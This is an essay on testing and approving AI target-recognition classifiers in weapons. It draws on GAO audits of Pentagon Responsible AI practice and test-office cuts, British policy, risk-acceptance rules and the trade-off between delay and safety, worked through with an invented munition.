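With a higher threshold, the munition will miss more tanks. It may also search for longer and encounter more non-targets on each sortie, so the developers have to check the false-positive rate per sortie as well as per object. For a component that detects people near a target, the safe change is to lower the threshold, since raising it would make the component overlook more people.

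It also doesn't help an army that wants the munition to attack a new type of tank. An update that adds this target has to add nominations. Some of them will be wrong, and the developers need new tests to find out how many.

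## How far does practice fall short, and how safe is safe enough?

A good method for testing an update doesn't help without the staff and time to use it. Much of the public evidence on whether these are available comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress.

### Ten Pentagon projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Department of Defense's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition, which is what the invented munition's classifier does.

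Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system on operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their requirements did not align with the department's six Responsible AI tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

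EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other four teams had not identified any operational risks. These teams may be more worrying than the six that had, because any learned component used in war carries some risk, and a team that has found none has probably not finished looking.

Without monitoring, an army might not learn that distribution shift had raised the classifier's error rate and that the safety case no longer applied. A team can reasonably leave the details of monitoring until later, but the munition needs storage for its images and a way to send them back, and both are easier to include before the design is fixed.

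These answers are weak evidence about the department as a whole. It had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO cautions that its sample cannot show how common the problems are. Even if the ten projects were a random sample, three "don't know" answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true share. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets came from a memo, not a binding instruction. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

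The tenets are also an imperfect measure of safety. A team could follow all six without estimating a false nomination rate. It could also have a sound safety case while neglecting the tenet on cooperation with allies.

The evidence about central support is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. The division that runs Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so it was inactive for most of the June to August 2025 survey. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's implementation plan were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October.

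Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the review, reports two survey answers that bear directly on safety cases. The Marine Corps said it could not use Responsible AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force said it found suppliers' proprietary models opaque about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A team that cannot find out where the training images came from cannot complete the data stage of AMLAS.

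Contracts can require suppliers to provide this information, but programme staff have to know to ask for it. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, defence officials told GAO that they were not prepared to share lessons from their purchases because the department's policies did not require anyone to collect them. Those lessons could include contract terms on data rights and testing, so if one programme fails to buy the right to inspect training images, the next may well do the same.

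### Fewer people to check the tests

Responsible AI is mostly guidance, but the law requires the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to approve operational test plans for major weapons programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

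According to a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The table's entries for May 2025 add up to only 89, so it apparently leaves out some of the 126 posts. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. On these figures, the number of programmes per post rose from between two and three to nearly four.

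The loss of expertise may matter more than the workload. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. An assessor without that background would struggle to judge whether the munition's tests under jamming were realistic.

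Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year and said they would help the Pentagon deploy weapons faster. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. The shorter list also makes the loss of oversight look larger than it is, because some programmes had been cancelled or merged with others.

Oversight is even more limited on the "middle tier" route, which lets programmes skip some of the usual acquisition steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the test office received $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to oversee more of these programmes, but only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list in February 2026. Action officers worried that the military services could use the route to avoid certain tests, though this concern does not establish that any service has done so.

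The public can now also see less of the results. By 31 July 2026 all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore them, a request also reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a claim about a weapon rests on nine live tests or 900.

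Testing also has problems that more staff would not fix. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a product) and get feedback from users throughout. The policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most spending on weapons, largely left these practices out. GAO examined documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that the programmes had adopted them.

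Early involvement is especially useful for a learned component. If testers arrive after training, they can measure how often the classifier mistakes harvesters for guns, but a year earlier they could have pointed out that nobody had planned to photograph any harvesters. The test office had already acknowledged in a 2023 plan that it needed updated guidance for testing systems with AI.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In the rejected recommendation, GAO had asked the Navy to require test plans that set out how users would give continuing feedback. GAO lists all 13 as open, with target dates for most between the end of 2026 and January 2028. In November 2025, Hegseth directed the department in a memorandum to modernise its test facilities but also to reduce test oversight. GAO had finished its draft months earlier and did not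 assess the memorandum's effect.

### Limits on use, and who sets them

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set new timelines for development and called for metrics of each system's effect on missions. GAO reports that the strategy also defined Responsible AI as using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A supplier may restrict a use on moral grounds or because it has not tested the product for that use, as a manufacturer might when labelling a munition "daylight only". If contracts exclude such restrictions, the military's safety case has to set the limits on untested uses.

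Reliability was one issue in the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over such restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement, but wanted to use the company's model for all lawful purposes.

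Neither statement gave an error rate, and they addressed different questions, since a lawful use can still be unreliable. Amodei's judgement was about general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle whether a small classifier trained only to recognise vehicles is good enough.

The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to discuss the command's acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December and to have it operating by October 2027. None of the milestones in the article changes the rules for testing or approval. Existing rules require a users' representative to agree to serious and high risks, but this check could become weaker if the command both buys and uses weapons, because buyer and user would answer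 to the same commander.

### The British record

In response to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, each of the ministry's component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that suitable processes exist and that staff can escalate problems. The ministry's own report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), summarises what these officers found and describes the work as "the start of a journey".

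A named officer in every organisation is useful because someone must have the standing to reject a safety case. But the appointments don't show that any officer has rejected a bad safety case. Nor does the longer list of American failings show that British practice is better, because the ministry is assessing itself, whereas GAO is independent of the Pentagon.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), the ministry's outside ethics advisers asked for more concrete evidence and suggested case studies of how projects had applied the AI principles, including the trade-offs and who made the decisions. For a weapon, a useful case study would describe a claim that reviewers rejected and what the developers changed as a result.

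### Three ways to set a limit

Better testing would show how dangerous a weapon is, but somebody still has to decide how much danger to accept. Britain's rule is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Other fields require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The United States relies on a named official to accept the risk.

Suppose a second sensor would cut a munition's chance of killing a bystander on a sortie from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Each munition flies once, so the sensor would prevent an average of 0.0005 deaths. If the ministry valued preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit would be £1,000 per munition. If it also decided that a cost "grossly outweighs" a benefit only when it is more than ten times the benefit, it would have to fit any suitable sensor costing up to £10,000.

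This British rule maintains pressure to improve a weapon that is already fairly safe, but its result depends heavily on the chosen multiplier and on what counts as a cost. For example, a heavy sensor might shorten the munition's range and force the launch crew closer to the enemy. The rule also sets no maximum level of risk. A munition that killed a bystander on one sortie in ten could pass if every improvement were far too expensive. British civil safety practice therefore adds an upper limit above which a risk is intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

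Comparison with an existing system can supply such a ceiling, but the result depends on the alternative, so a developer who may choose the comparison can make almost any weapon look acceptable. A munition that kills a bystander on one sortie in 1,000 may be a great improvement if the army would otherwise shell the farmland with unguided artillery, but if the army would otherwise have held its fire, those deaths are all additional.

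A named official can consider things that a formula leaves out, such as an army about to be overrun, and the signature shows who is responsible for the decision. But two officials could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and neither is likely to be among the people the weapon puts at risk. The official also needs someone outside the programme to assess its evidence, which is one reason the cuts to the test office matter.

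It is probably best to combine all three. An army could use the existing weapon's record to set a ceiling, require developers to go below it wherever reasonably practicable, and have a named official confirm that the evidence shows both requirements are met. This would still not settle whose deaths to count.

### Whose deaths count?

The sensor calculation counted every bystander. If the programme counted only its own side's soldiers, who made up one in ten of the people at risk, the benefit would fall to £100 per munition and the most the ministry had to spend to £1,000. A £5,000 sensor that was compulsory under the original count would then be optional, although the weapon and the rule were the same.

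A comparison with existing weapons can hide a transfer of risk in the same way. For example, an attack by a ground crew might carry a 1% chance that one of the crew dies and a 0.1% chance that a civilian dies. Sending the munition instead might remove the risk to the crew but raise the risk to civilians to 0.4%. Expected deaths would fall by almost two thirds, but the risk to civilians would quadruple.

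A commander could defend that trade by pointing to a duty to protect the soldiers under their command. A critic could reply that soldiers, unlike the farmer, are trained and equipped for danger and take part in the fighting, and that the farmer has no say in the choice of weapon. Both arguments have some force, and engineering cannot settle how much weight each should get. But if the safety case gives separate figures for a country's own forces, its allies and civilians, readers can see the transfer of risk that a single total would hide.

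Allies need their own risk figure because they can be exposed to a risk that another country accepted. The safety of the British crew killed by a Patriot battery in 2003 depended on American classification rules. An American users' representative would represent the battery's operators rather than allied pilots flying past it.

Civilian deaths are also the easiest to undercount. An army usually knows when one of its own soldiers has died, but it may never check whether anyone died in a destroyed tractor. A rule that values all lives equally will still favour soldiers if the records of civilian deaths are less complete.

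### Does delay cost lives?

In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI endangered national security more than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. The claim is sweeping, but there is a serious argument for it. An army that waits for a better weapon keeps using the old one, which may be worse for everybody, including civilians.

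Suppose the artillery in use kills a bystander on one mission in 100, and the munition's true rate is one in 1,000. During the ten months needed for 3,000 test sorties, the artillery would fire 3,000 missions at ten a day and kill about 30 bystanders. The munition would have killed about three. The delay would therefore lead to about 27 more bystander deaths, not counting any soldiers' deaths the munition might have prevented.

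Nobody knows the munition's real failure rate before testing it. If it were actually five in 100, introducing the munition at once would kill about 15 bystanders a month instead of three. A one-month test can guard against this. Completing 300 sorties without a failure supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the munition is no worse than the artillery. If the munition is as good as its developers believe, waiting that month would lead to fewer than three additional deaths. The test would wrongly delay a munition that good about 26% of the time, because even one failure would require more test sorties.

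So the argument from delay supports a shorter first test, followed by limited use while more evidence is collected, but it does not support skipping the test. It also holds only if the artillery's record is known, the test conditions resemble those of the war, and the munition replaces artillery missions instead of adding new ones.

Some of the delay has nothing to do with safety. GAO examined 79 major programmes in June 2025, and their expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years. GAO says problems found in testing often just show that the original plans were unrealistic, and argues that involving testers earlier would speed up delivery. If a list of images to collect leaves out harvesters, adding them takes an afternoon, but finding the omission in the final trials can delay the programme by a season.

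Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make the opposing case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones and have used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. They think military AI should meet the same kind of risk thresholds as other safety-critical and defence systems, and that weakening those thresholds would damage national security and endanger civilians. An unreliable weapon can kill the troops it was meant to help, as happened in both Patriot accidents.

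Their argument is mainly about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, so it applies less directly to a small vehicle classifier. The test office cuts don't prove it either, because fewer assessors doesn't mean a change in any official limit on risk. But the cuts make it more likely that a weapon over the limit will get through testing. The case for speed would be more convincing if the Pentagon were adding testers to finish sooner.

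### Three kinds of gap

Evidence is sometimes missing from a safety case because nobody did the work, sometimes because experts have not agreed on how to do it, and sometimes because nobody knows how. Officials should respond differently to each reason.

| Gap | Examples for the munition | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods that the programme has not applied | No flights in harvest week, no planted errors in operator drills, no plan for monitoring in service | Withhold approval until the team does the work |
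| Methods without an agreed standard | How many harvester images are enough, how much a retrained classifier may differ before it needs a new review, how to combine doubts about 50 subclaims | Let the developers justify their choice, and pay a separate team to challenge it |
| Claims that no current method can support | A failure rate of one in a million from testing alone, how often an enemy will use decoys, a complete list of failure modes | Drop or narrow the claim, and restrict use to match |

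Most of the American failings described above belong in the first row, because filling seven vacant posts, deciding who will monitor a system and bringing in testers early require no scientific advance. The lack of agreed guidance for testing AI belongs in the second row, as does the unfinished aviation standard that the American and European committees were working on. GAO's recommendations would not help much with the third row, because even a fully staffed test office could not predict an enemy's next decoy.

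Confusing these gaps gives programmes excuses. A team that never ran test flights in harvest week may say that nobody can predict the next war, although it could have found the harvest dates in a farming calendar. The opposite mistake is to promise more test flights to establish how often an enemy will use decoys, which test flights cannot show. That promise may be enough to get a weapon approved for now, and nobody writes the restriction that should have replaced the missing evidence.

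Shortfalls are harder to judge where no standard exists, because a developer's own choice may be sound. Once regulators set a minimum number of harvester images, for example, a team that collects fewer will not have done the required work.
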